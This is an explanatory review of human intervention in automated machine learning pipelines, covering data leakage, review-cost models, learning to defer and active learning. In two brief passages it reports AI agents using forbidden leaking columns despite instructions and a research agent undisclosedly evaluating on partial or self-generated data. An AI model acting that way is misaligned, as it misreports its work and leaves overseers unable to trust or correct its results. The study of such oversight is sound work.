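# Where people should intervene in automated machine learning pipelines

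## Machine learning pipelines and the places where people can intervene

A machine learning pipeline is the sequence of stages that turns a question and raw data into a working model, a program that learns from past cases to make predictions about new ones. The pipeline starts with a goal and a metric for scoring success. The next stages deal with the data, their labels (the recorded answers for past cases) and the features (the pieces of information the model may use). The remaining stages are a search through types of model and their settings, evaluation on cases the model has not seen, deployment, and monitoring for as long as the model is in use. Published counts of the stages differ, mostly because authors group them differently. *Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (Amershi, Begel and colleagues, 2019) describes nine stages at Microsoft, *Visualization and Automation in Data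 Science* (Rogers, Anastacio and colleagues) uses eight, and *The Roles and Modes of Human Interactions with Automated Machine Learning Systems* (Khuat, Kedziora and Gabrys, 2022) uses five.

Software can now do much of the work in a machine learning pipeline, but people still intervene. An intervention is any act by which a person changes what an automated pipeline does, from writing down the goal to switching the model off. People have limited time, so it matters which stages they spend it on.

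### A model that predicts cancellations

Phone companies try to predict which customers will cancel so that they can make them an offer before they leave. IBM's *Telco customer churn (11.1.3+)* (2019) describes a sample dataset for making such predictions, about a fictional company with 7,043 customers in California. Its Churn Reason column ("churn" means customers leaving) contains the reasons the company collects from customers when they leave, so it has entries only for former customers.

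Suppose an automated pipeline receives this table and an instruction to predict cancellation as accurately as possible. The search finds that any entry under Churn Reason means the customer left. The rule also holds for the test cases, which come from the same table, so the model scores almost perfectly. The company then runs the model on current customers. None of them has given a reason for leaving, so the model predicts that nearly all will stay. This is a silent error, a mistake that raises no error message and leaves a result that looks complete.

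This fault is called leakage, which *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines as the introduction of information about the target that the modeller should not have. Professionals make this mistake too. The software company C3 AI describes an early model for detecting electricity theft that performed extremely well, but its developers then noticed that it relied on one work-order code. Some investigators entered that code after a fraud had occurred but before the official fraud database was updated.

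A person could prevent the cancellation error at the first stage with a one-sentence instruction to predict who will cancel this quarter using only what the company knows on the quarter's first day. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a very similar instruction on AI agents, which are language models that plan and carry out many steps with tools. The agents had to predict deaths in hospital from synthetic records that included columns hospitals complete only after admission, such as length of stay. When told only to maximise the score, agents built on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-astra each chose such columns in all ten runs. When told to predict at admission and use nothing later, neither chose them in any of ten runs. The instruction does not work on every model. In an earlier batch, DeepSeek V3 used the forbidden columns in nine of ten runs despite the instruction, while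 a Claude model avoided them in a chat test even without it.

The choice of metric belongs to the same stage and affects what people can notice later. Bao and colleagues scored their agents by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor. Models with and without the leak differed by only about 0.06 on that measure. Many leaks, unlike the one in the cancellation model, don't produce a suspiciously high score.

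The data stage needs someone who knows how the company creates its records. Qlik's *Data leakage*, a help page for a commercial modelling tool, lists churn reason and churn date among the columns to suspect, along with "static customer tenure", presumably because a tenure figure that has stopped growing marks a customer who has left. Other columns are harder to judge. IBM's table includes a satisfaction score from 1 to 5, but its description does not give the date of the rating. The score is a good feature if it came from a routine survey in the spring, but it leaks the outcome if the company collected it in an exit survey, and the scores alone don't show which survey was used. Labels require similar knowledge. IBM's status column has three values, Churned, Stayed and Joined, and somebody has to decide whether customers who joined in the quarter belong in the training data.

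Feature building can bring the leak back after someone has deleted the offending column. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) discusses one way this happens, target encoding, which replaces a category with a statistic of the outcome. A pipeline might replace each postcode with the cancellation rate in that postcode. If the rate includes the customer's own cancellation, the feature contains part of the answer. Reading the column names won't reveal this. When Bao and colleagues renamed the leaking columns in their hospital data, a filter for suspicious names went from catching the leak in all ten runs to missing it in all ten. An automatic check on where each column came from, and when, still caught it every time. Some checks at this stage are therefore better left to software, provided that someone has recorded the dates correctly.

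People have fewer ways to intervene during model search. Trying more models does not remove the leaking column, and in the hospital data a simple procedure that added whichever feature most improved the score picked every leaking feature in all ten repetitions. A person could still check which columns the leading models depend on. At evaluation, the remedy is to predict using only what the company knew on 1 March, then compare the predictions with what happened by June. Testing on a random sample of rows from the finished table does not limit the model to what was known on that date.

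If nobody has caught the error by deployment, the company can run the model on live customers for a few weeks without acting on its predictions. This would reveal the empty column at once. After that, the company can only rely on monitoring, which means waiting a quarter to see who cancelled, when it is too late to keep those customers.

Earlier intervention is probably better for this error, but not for every error. In IBM's fictional story, a new competitor moves into the San Diego area and takes customers with better offers. A model trained on the previous year's data would not account for this, however carefully someone had specified it, and only a person or program monitoring the results could detect the problem.

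### Kinds of intervention

The acts in the example fall into six kinds.

| Intervention | What the person does | In the cancellation pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying | Sets the goal, the metric or the limits of the search in advance | Fixes the date from which the model must predict |
| Labelling | Supplies the answer for a case | Decides whether a customer who moved house and reopened an account "cancelled" |
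| Correcting | Changes something the pipeline has produced | Deletes Churn Reason from the features |
| Approving | Lets a proposed step go ahead, or refuses it | Signs off the model for release |
| Taking over | Does the task by hand for a time | Chooses this month's offers without the model |
| Stopping | Halts a run or withdraws a model | Switches the model off when its predictions fail |

Each kind of intervention requires different abilities. Specifying requires anticipating errors. An approver has to notice that something is wrong, but a corrector also has to know how to fix it. Labelling can be fairly simple work, done one case at a time by someone who has never seen the model.

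Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, uses "intervention" more narrowly, for temporary changes after which the automated process resumes. For example, a driver halts automatic parking while a group of children passes, or a plant operator rejects a warning that a pump is about to fail or raises the alarm threshold for that one case. In Herrmann's view, users who must intervene repeatedly need a different or reconfigured system. By that reasoning, an analyst who deletes the same column every month for the cancellation model should change the specification. The wider sense of intervention suits pipelines better because it covers both the monthly fix and the permanent one, and a company has to choose between them.

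A second distinction is whether the system waits for a person. A system with a human in the loop needs a person's input to proceed, and each point where it pauses for a response is a checkpoint. If the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and may step in, the human is on the loop. The European Union's 2019 expert guidelines define "human in the loop" more loosely, as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system", which the guidelines describe as often impossible or undesirable (quoted in the law firm Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). Under this definition, a person must be able to intervene, but the system need not wait for them. Discussions of "keeping a human in the loop" often switch between the two meanings.

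Engineers who build agents combine these arrangements. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of agent loops (written instructions for running an agent repeatedly) and found human approval steps in 36% of them, mostly where an action was destructive, financial, external or in live production. At Meta, Li, Liang and Raj (2026, *MLE Agents*) kept people on the loop while agents redesigned a search-ranking model through 1,097 completed experiments. Across two versions of the system, engineers suggested ideas, listed directions that had failed, tightened the training limits and replaced the objective, all without pausing the agents. They replaced the objective because the original, a measure of how well the model predicted clicks, rewarded success on trivially predictable results. As with the cancellation error, the score could rise for a reason of no practical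 use, so gains in testing did not reliably carry over to users.

### Levels of automation

Older research on aircraft and industrial control offers more precise terms. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank set out a ten-point scale. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto it. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A designer can choose a level of automation for each function, which is how much of it the machine does. They considered this choice important because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it.

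In the cancellation system, a nightly program might collect the billing records and the model might calculate every customer's risk, both without human involvement. These two functions sit near the top of the scale. The software then draws up a shortlist and a manager chooses from it, which puts the decision at about level 3. Sending the offers might be automatic again. The manager can't detect the leak from the shortlist, because it entered with the billing records and the list shows only names. Rating each function separately shows that the manager is involved only after the leak has entered, which a single label such as "human-supervised" would hide.

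The scheme has a weaker record at predicting how people will perform. Jamieson and Skraaning, who work on complex process control, agree with Kaber, an earlier critic, that such models may not describe how operators of complex systems behave, which leaves a gap between prediction and observation. The levels are safer to use for describing a design than for forecasting its results.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to placing human control and computer automation at opposite ends of a single scale, because this implies that more of one means less of the other. Shneiderman argues that designers can have both, as with surgical robots, which are highly automated and let surgeons make more precise cuts. The alternative is a chart with a separate axis for each. Airbags belong at high automation and low human control because nobody has time to intervene, piano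 playing belongs at the opposite corner, and complex and poorly understood tasks call for a high level of both. Too much of either is dangerous, which *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates as the risks of over-automation and over-control. To limit the danger of too much human control, some trains have systems that stop the driver from taking a curve too fast.

The objection applies more strongly to the ten-point scale than to the four functions, since a designer can already automate analysis fully and leave decisions to people. The trade-off remains within each function, though, and there Shneiderman has a point. Software can train thousands of cancellation models overnight while an analyst decides which columns it may use, sees which ones the selected model depends on, and can return to last month's version, all without slowing the search. However, Shneiderman argues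 from examples of good and bad design, which cannot show how often people use such controls well.

### Three generations of tools

Studies of intervention in pipelines cover three generations of tools, and the person's job differs in each. In interactive machine learning, a person makes small corrections and sees the model change in rapid cycles. For example, they might mark a few customers as wrongly classified, watch the predictions shift, and then mark a few more. Yuen (2026), in *Advancing Cognitive Pairwise Comparisons for Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence and Data Science*, cites a review that places interactive machine learning between active learning and machine teaching in how much agency the human has. In active learning, the algorithm chooses which examples a person should label, while in machine teaching the person directs what the model learns.

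AutoML is software that automatically searches for features, models and settings for a dataset. Yuen describes a typical system in which the user uploads a table and the software prepares the data, chooses and tunes the algorithms, and trains and deploys the resulting model. Khuat and colleagues insist that the aim is to make human involvement unnecessary but still possible. They also complain that many tools don't show how they build a model, which leaves users unsure where they could apply their own knowledge.

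Agents can change more of the pipeline than AutoML can. They write their own code, so they can invent features, rearrange the data or change how an evaluation runs, and a person may see only the final write-up. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) reports that a research agent called Agent Laboratory evaluated its method on only part of the data in one case and on data it had generated in another, and neither paper disclosed this. Reviewers therefore have to check the code and data as well as the report, which means doing a few large inspections instead of the many small corrections people make in interactive machine learning.

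### Trust, reliance and control

Whether people can do any of these jobs depends on trust, reliance and control, which are easy to confuse. Trust is a person's belief that the system will do what they want. Reliance is whether the person accepts, checks or overrides the system's output. Control is the person's practical ability to change what the system does, which requires seeing what is happening, knowing how to change it, and having time to do so.

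Trust, reliance and control were separate in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice. Its flight-control software, MCAS, acted on readings from a single sensor. By Shneiderman's account, the designers believed the system could not fail, so the manual did not mention it and pilots were not trained to switch to manual override. The designers therefore trusted MCAS, while pilots relied on it whenever they flew the aircraft but could hardly have trusted software they had not heard of. A manual override existed, but pilots who did not know what to override, or how, had very little control.

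Less dramatic gaps between trust, use and control are common. Parasuraman and Riley note that trust, workload and risk can all affect whether operators use automation, but that these factors interact and vary so much between people that use is hard to predict. A manager who doubts the cancellation model may still approve it because checking it would take days. The manager would then report low trust on a questionnaire despite the approval in the log. To test the manager's control, a researcher would have to plant a fault and see whether the manager could find and fix it.

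### What each kind of evidence can establish

Recommending an intervention at a given stage requires knowing how much correct human input would improve the result and how often real people would supply it at a reasonable cost, but few studies measure both.

Mathematical models show when asking a person is worth the expense, given assumed error rates and costs, but they cannot supply the error rates. Simulations replace the person with a program that answers with a chosen accuracy. Some experiments use a scripted expert, which is human input prepared in advance and inserted at fixed points. Both methods are good at isolating the value of input at a given stage. The *LeakBench* comparison does this by adding one instruction and keeping everything else in the set-up the same. It shows what the sentence about admission time can do for some agents, but not whether a busy analyst would think to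 write it.

In laboratory experiments, researchers assign live participants at random to different tools or checkpoints, so they can tell whether the design caused people to notice more planted errors. The tasks are usually short, though, and participants have less to lose than the manager of a real product. Field experiments involve real work and real stakes, but they usually test only one or two arrangements in one organisation. Natural experiments use a change that somebody else made, such as a new approval rule, and assume that nothing else relevant changed with it.

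Interviews reveal reasons, workarounds and types of failure that experimenters did not think to plant, but not how common they are. Surveys can estimate how widely people hold an opinion if enough of the right people answer. Rogers and colleagues received 11 responses, all from researchers. Most respondents wanted more automation of data preparation, the stage where a person might have caught the Churn Reason column, but the sample is too small to conclude much from this. Stated preferences may also fail to predict behaviour. In a 2025 study by Korowicz and Thommes that Yuen summarises, people strongly preferred models whose features humans and algorithms had chosen together, but this preference made no significant difference to how much they relied on the advice.

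Usage logs record behaviour directly, such as how long an approval took or how often someone overrode a prediction. They don't show what the person was thinking or, unless somebody checks the outcomes, whether the override was right. Case reports from working pipelines can show that a failure or a remedy occurs under real conditions, often in useful detail, but they rarely isolate its effect. At Meta, the share of experiments that the agents accepted rose from 15.6% to 29.6% after the redesign that included the new objective. Li and colleagues point out that the search budget also changed and that the comparison was not controlled, so it is unknown how much of the rise came from the objective itself.

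## Mathematical models of when to ask a person

The simplest mathematical model of when to ask a person to review an automated pipeline compares the review's certain cost with its uncertain benefit. Let p be the probability that the work contains a flaw, and d the probability that the reviewer finds a flaw when there is one. Finding it avoids a loss L, the damage the flaw would have done minus the cost of repairing it. The review costs c whether or not there is a flaw. Reviewers also sometimes object to sound work, so let f be the probability that they object when the work is sound, and K the cost of each false alarm, such as the days an analyst spends investigating a harmless column.

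The review avoids the loss only if a flaw exists and the reviewer finds it, so its expected benefit is p·d·L. False alarms arise only when the work is sound, which has probability 1 − p, so their expected cost is (1 − p)·f·K. Review therefore pays when

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·K

The left side is a product, so a large possible loss cannot justify a review on its own. If the reviewer is very unlikely to recognise the flaw, the review has almost no benefit, however much damage the flaw would do.

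*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads fields from financial documents. If a field has probability q of being correct, and probability r of still being wrong after review, review lowers the expected loss only when q < 1 − r − c/L, where L is now the whole cost of an error. Suppose a review costs $1 and leaves 3% of fields wrong. When an error costs $100, a person should review any field whose chance of being correct is below 96%. When an error costs $5, the cut-off falls to 77%. Using a single confidence threshold for every field would waste reviews on cheap errors or let expensive ones through.

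### Two checkpoints for the cancellation model

Suppose the phone company thinks its cancellation model has a one-in-ten chance of containing a leak, and that releasing a leaking model would cost $50,000. An analyst can check the list of features before the search begins, or check the finished model's predictions on live customers before release. Either check costs $200. The early check finds a leak 40% of the time, and the repair then costs $500. The late check finds a leak 80% of the time, since it is easy to notice when a model predicts that almost nobody will leave, but the repair costs $8,000 because the company has to rebuild the features and repeat the search. These figures are invented and leave out false alarms.

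| Checks | Reviews | Expected repairs | Expected loss from missed leaks | Total | Total if each check finds only 10% of leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Early only | $200 | $20 | $3,000 | $3,220 | $4,705 |
| Late only | $200 | $640 | $1,000 | $1,840 | $4,780 |
| Both | $400 | $404 | $600 | $1,404 | $4,527 |

The totals for both checks assume that the company always pays for both and that their chances of finding a leak are independent. Both checks then miss a leak with probability 0.6 × 0.2, or 12%.

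If only one check is used, the late one is better, although its repairs cost sixteen times as much. Finding a leak early saves $49,500, and finding it late saves $42,000. This 18% advantage is too small to make up for the early check's detection rate, which is half that of the late check. The early check would have to find about 68% of leaks to match the late one. Timing determines the choice only when the two checks are about equally good at finding the flaw, as in the last column, where the early check is slightly cheaper.

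In the last column, the two poor checks together reduce the expected cost by less than a tenth. Adding another late check of the same quality would save a further $140, whereas raising the existing late check's detection rate from 10% to 80% would save $2,646. How easy a flaw is to detect therefore matters as much as how early people check for it, and a company may do better to make flaws easier to see than to add another approval step. Poor detection is a realistic worry, since Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people reviewing an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects.

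False alarms could remove even the small remaining benefit. At a 10% detection rate, the early check alone saves $295 per model. If the analyst also objected to one sound model in ten, and each objection cost more than about $3,300 in delay, the company would lose money by checking.

### What determines the detection rate

The single number d combines noticing a flaw with correcting it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) separates these in a simulation of SNAP, the US food assistance programme. In the main version, an AI system flags 80% of the errors it can detect, and human reviewers correct 80% of the real errors among the flags. When staff review only flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions meet their error target if either figure is reduced to 60%, and 21 do if either is raised to 100%. Better flagging and better correction therefore help about equally in this simulation.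 Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raises the count to between 24 and 27, because staff can then find errors that the AI cannot detect.

The share of errors a reviewer catches also depends on effort, and the first few minutes of checking may achieve the most. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the reviewer of AI-written drafts. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine lines was worthwhile when more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. The reviewer almost always checked every line or none, and switched between the two near that error rate. When given a fixed number of lookups, it caught 32% of planted errors with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

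On these figures, near the break-even point, a single lookup takes less expected time than either skipping the check or checking everything. If 5% of drafts contain an error, skipping the check loses an expected 30 minutes and checking everything takes 27. A single lookup takes 3 minutes and loses about 20 more to the errors it misses, for a total of about 23. For the same reason, a quick look at the most suspicious feature might be a good use of an analyst's time, provided the analyst is as good at choosing where to look.

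### How much of an agent's work to review

An agent may take hundreds of actions, so a company has to choose what share of them to review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models the cost per action as r(1 − a) + h·a(1 + βa), where a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, r is the cost of reviewing an action, and h is the expected harm from an unreviewed one. β measures how far errors spread through later unreviewed actions.

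If errors do not spread (β = 0), the best policy is to review every action when the harm per action, h, exceeds the review cost, r, and to review none otherwise. When errors do spread, the best share of actions to review can lie between none and all. In the worked cases, an agent whose harm per action is about a third of the review cost should take 78% of its actions without review. That share falls to 8% at a ratio of 0.8, and to zero once harm exceeds the review cost. The formula is a conceptual model that has not been estimated from data, and it assumes that a reviewed action does no harm. If the reviewer found only a tenth of the flaws, the case for reviewing everything would be far weaker.

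The amount of work oversight takes also depends on where in the workflow a person reviews decisions. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) calculates it from how often an agent is expected to reach each kind of decision. A checkpoint on a decision that comes up forty times in a run requires forty reviews, so approving a plan once may take much less work than approving every step that follows from it. This saves work only if the reviewer can recognise a bad plan before seeing its results.

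### Acting, asking or doing nothing

An agent that is unsure what its user wants can also ask. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) shows when asking is better than acting or doing nothing. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft research program that read the user's email and offered to open the calendar or draft an appointment. LookOut used the text of each message to estimate the probability g that the user wanted this help.

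The value of each option depends on whether the user wants the help, weighted by probability:

expected value of acting = g × (value if wanted) + (1 − g) × (value if unwanted)

The same calculation applies to doing nothing. Suppose that opening the calendar is worth 1 if the user wants it and 0 if not. Doing nothing is worth 1 if the user wants no help and 0.3 if they do, since they can still open the calendar themselves. If g is the probability that the user wants the calendar opened, the expected value is g for acting and 1 − 0.7g for doing nothing. The program should therefore act only when g is above about 0.59, where the two values are equal.

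Now suppose the program can also ask, and that asking is worth 0.9 whatever the answer, because it takes a little of the user's attention. The program should do nothing when g is below 0.14, ask when g is between 0.14 and 0.90, and act when g is higher. If the user is busy and asking is worth only 0.7, the program should ask only when g is between 0.43 and 0.70. If asking is worth less than 0.59, the program should never ask.

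Horvitz's thresholds for acting depend on the user's circumstances. The threshold rises when the user is concentrating on another task, because an unwanted calendar window is more disruptive then, and falls when the user is in a hurry and loses more if the program fails to help. LookOut came with default values, but users could change them or set the thresholds directly. It also waited longer before offering help with long messages, because users in Horvitz's studies spent longer reading those first.

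*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to language-model agents. The agents ask a question when the expected improvement from the answer outweighs the effort the question demands of the user. This avoids a fixed confidence threshold, which developers would have to adjust for each task.

All these rules depend on the system's own estimate of its uncertainty. If an agent assigns a 99% probability that a leaking column is legitimate, it will keep the column without asking. The rules can reduce errors when the estimated uncertainty is high, but catching a silent error made with high confidence requires a checkpoint that does not depend on that estimate.

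### Handing single cases to a person

Once a model is in use, the same question arises for each prediction. The oldest answer is a rule from Chow, who published on the subject in 1957 and 1970. *Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting under Future Uncertainty* (2025) states the rule this way: a model should decline to predict when its highest probability for any answer is below 1 − c, where c is the cost of declining as a fraction of the cost of an error. If an error costs $100 and declining costs $20, the model should decline whenever its highest probability is below 80%. *Removable Defects* (2026) concludes from this that operators must be able to change the threshold when the stakes change. A threshold that suits a $10 discount would be too lax for closing someone's account.

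Chow's rule assigns a fixed cost to declining, so it ignores which cases the person handles well. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) compares the person with the model on each case. If asking costs nothing, the system should defer when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model. If asking has a cost, the person's chance of being right must exceed the model's by more than that cost, again measured as a fraction of the cost of an error. Suppose the cancellation model is 70% likely to be right about a customer and the manager is 80% likely to be. The system should defer if asking costs 5% as much as an error, but not if it costs 15% as much. If the model's chance is 55% and the manager's is 50%, the system should never defer, even though the model is unsure.

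Mozannar and Sontag also argue for training the model and the deferral rule together. They imagine data from two groups, where an expert classifies one group perfectly and the model can only separate classes with a straight line. A model trained alone is fitted to both groups and may classify neither well. Joint training can fit the model mainly to the second group, because the deferral rule sends the first to the expert. In an image experiment with a simulated expert and 2,000 training examples, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy, against 62.3% for a method that trained the two parts separately and compared their confidence.

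The improvement can require more human work. In another of their experiments, which simulated a person using real annotators' answers, joint training reached 96.3% accuracy and the separate method 95.1%, but the jointly trained system deferred about 48% of the images and the separately trained one about 21%. Whether the extra 1.2 points justify more than twice as many questions depends on the cost of an answer, which this comparison set to zero.

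Average accuracy is also a poor guide to how much human work a system will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, the first needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the second 29.6%. A plausible explanation is that the second system gave better signals of which cases it would get wrong.

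Deferral can also distribute errors unfairly even when the person is fair. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on tweets by measuring how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English as hateful or offensive. The gap in false-positive rates was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups. When a confidence-based rule combined the two, the gap rose to 0.449. A company therefore has to test the complete system, because a person and a model that do well separately may not do well together.

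### Unknown error rates and shared blind spots

Companies rarely have the values of p and d that the formulas require, but a rough guess is sometimes enough. In the cancellation example, the early check is worthwhile whenever the chance of a leak is above about 1%, so a company doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 5% or 15%. If the check detects 10% of leaks, the break-even chance rises to 4%, and the accuracy of the estimate matters more.

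A system that defers cases to a person can learn how accurate its model is only from the cases it defers. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) studies a language model that either answers a question or sends it to an expert. If the model answers, nobody finds out whether it was right. A system that relies on the model's average record so far can overestimate its accuracy on some type of question, stop deferring those questions, and never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. The remedy is to use deliberately low estimates of the model's accuracy until enough expert answers have arrived. Early questions to the expert therefore serve partly to gather information, as in active learning.

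The model's confidence is an unreliable substitute for this evidence. Saketos and colleagues measured confidence by generating 20 answers to each question and counting how many agreed. On a set of medical questions, unanimous answers were right only 79% of the time for one model and 68% for a smaller one. A rule that treated the level of agreement as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as their best learning method.

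The $1,404 total for two checks also assumes that the checks are independent, so that the late check finds 80% of the leaks the early one missed. If the late check would instead find every leak the early one finds, and still 80% overall, then 20% of leaks escape both checks, the total rises to $1,740, and adding the early check to the late one saves $100 instead of $436. The checks' misses are likely to be somewhat correlated if the same analyst does both checks, or if both reviewers rely on the same wrong description of a column.

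Multi-step agents raise the same difficulty. *The Stochastic Gap* estimates the chance that an agent finishes without help by treating the success of each step as conditionally independent of the others. Under simple independence, an agent that is right 95% of the time at each of 20 steps would finish without an error 36% of the time. If one early misunderstanding causes most of the errors, more runs may be entirely correct, and the failed ones may contain many mistakes. Correcting that misunderstanding early would then help more than the calculation suggests.

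### Reviewers with limited time and attention

The basic rule considers each review separately, as if another reviewer were always available. In the model of Saketos and colleagues, deferred questions join a queue, so each one delays those behind it. The system should defer only if the expected loss from a wrong answer exceeds the cost of review plus the loss from this delay.

In the main test by Saketos and colleagues, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. If an expert is always free, the system should defer any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. If the expert can finish a question in only 35% of rounds, this threshold never exceeds about 69%, and it falls as the queue grows. Once eight questions are waiting, the system cannot defer at all. The same prediction may therefore deserve review when the queue is short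 but not when it is long. Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right, so their model leaves out any mistakes that a long queue might cause.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a reviewer whose accuracy rises as they settle into the task and then declines with each further case. On one example curve, accuracy begins at 80%, peaks at 95% and eventually approaches 50%. Because each deferral moves the person along this curve, deferring an easy case now can make them less accurate on a hard one later. The system learns to allow for this while keeping the person's share of the work between a lower and an upper limit. It outperformed methods that assumed constant human accuracy, but the tests used simulated people who followed the assumed curve and did not recover during a session.

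Measurements of real reviewers support the concern but don't confirm that particular curve. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. In the cost rule, this means the false alarm rate f rose from about 17% to 28%, so tired reviewers may cost money through false alarms as well as missed flaws.

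Mou and colleagues built a deferral rule that depends on the time and on the person's recent record. They tested it partly by replaying 200 real answers from each of three image annotators. Compared with a rule that ignored time, it improved accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the last gain was not clearly different from zero. In the matching simulations, most of the gain came from learning how performance usually declines. Removing all feedback on the person's current performance lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. When the decline is predictable, a company might get much of the benefit just by sending people fewer cases late in a session.

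With this remedy, the model decides more cases alone as the reviewer tires, but a system that seldom defers cannot detect that the reviewer has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to check. They also warn that giving the model more cases reduces human oversight if the model is making the errors, so the person should still be able to override it.

### When people actually take over

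In deferral models, the system decides when to involve a person, whereas a human on the loop decides when to step in. Simulations of a human on the loop often assume that people react to a single bad action. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with eight people who supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three manipulation tasks. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps.

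The researchers trained a separate reference model to estimate how good each action was. By this measure, the robot's actions were nearly as good when people took over as at other times, but in the preceding steps, progress towards the goal had stalled or reversed. A simulated supervisor that stepped in after stalled progress identified 61% of the real intervention moments in held-out data. One that reacted to single bad actions identified 45%, and one that intervened at random, as often as people did, identified 8%.

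Stalled progress is a weak predictor of any particular takeover. Only 17.5% of the moments predicted from stalled progress were real interventions, compared with 11.4% of those predicted from single bad actions. It was more useful for comparing training methods, since it ranked six of them in the same order as tests with four human supervisors did.

The corrections were often poor. By the reference model's estimate, the actions people chose during takeovers led to routes about 3.2 times as long as the best available, compared with 1.9 times for actions in human demonstrations. About 30% of takeover segments moved the robot further from success. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections. A model that treats every intervention as a successful repair would therefore overestimate the benefit of intervening.

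The study had only eight participants, all of whom had controlled robots remotely before. They followed a protocol of intervening when the robot seemed unsuccessful or was making too little progress, so when they stepped in may partly reflect how they understood their role. A robot arm's failures are also easier to see than those of most data pipelines.

If people watch pipelines in the same way, however, they would find the cancellation leak especially hard to catch. The leaking column makes the test score jump, which looks like excellent progress, so a supervisor who waits for the search to stall would have no reason to step in. The company would need to check the features on a schedule, even while the scores were improving.

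## Simulated experts: choosing labels and guiding model search

People can contribute to training by labelling examples and by suggesting which settings a model search should try. Researchers who study these contributions usually use a simulated expert instead of a live person, often a program that returns a stored answer to each query from the algorithm. This lets them easily repeat an experiment many times, but it doesn't reproduce a real person's limited availability or fatigue.

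### Uncertainty sampling

Suppose the phone company wants a model that identifies complaints in which customers threaten to leave. It has thousands of complaints, but an employee has time to read only a few hundred. The company could use active learning to choose which ones the employee reads. A common rule is uncertainty sampling, which picks the complaints whose predicted labels are least certain.

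The employee first labels a small random set, and the company trains a rough model on it. The model then estimates the probability that each remaining complaint contains a threat. The uncertainty is 1 minus the probability of the more likely answer, so it is highest, at 0.5, when both answers are equally likely. These four complaints are invented.

| Complaint | Probability of a threat | Uncertainty | Probability after retraining | Uncertainty after retraining |
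|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.45 | (labelled) | (labelled) |
| D | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The employee reads C first and finds no threat. Retraining lowers the probabilities for B and D, which use similar wording. D was previously more uncertain than B, but B now comes next. The cycle continues until time or money runs out. Companies usually collect a batch of labels before each retraining, so the employee doesn't have to wait after every answer.

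Uncertainty sampling, like other rules that rely on a system's own estimate of its uncertainty, can miss mistakes the system makes confidently. If complaint A is a joke that the model has misclassified, the employee will probably never see it.

Active learning dates back to at least 1994, and uncertainty sampling is still the usual choice. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 144 people who work on language processing and collected details of 33 recent projects with human annotators. Respondents considered 91% of the projects successful, but only 67% rated active learning itself as effective. Even the 67% may be too high, because the researchers recruited partly by emailing 601 people who had written papers on active learning.

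Choosing which examples to label can bring little gain over picking them at random. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments, using labels that six crowdworkers had supplied in advance. The simulation began with 30 labels and added 50 more in each of ten rounds. None of the four selection rules tested reliably beat random selection. Uncertainty sampling came closest, finishing ahead on all four classifiers with human labels, but only by 0.002 to 0.026 on the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A language model had already removed off-topic comments, which probably left less room to improve on random selection.

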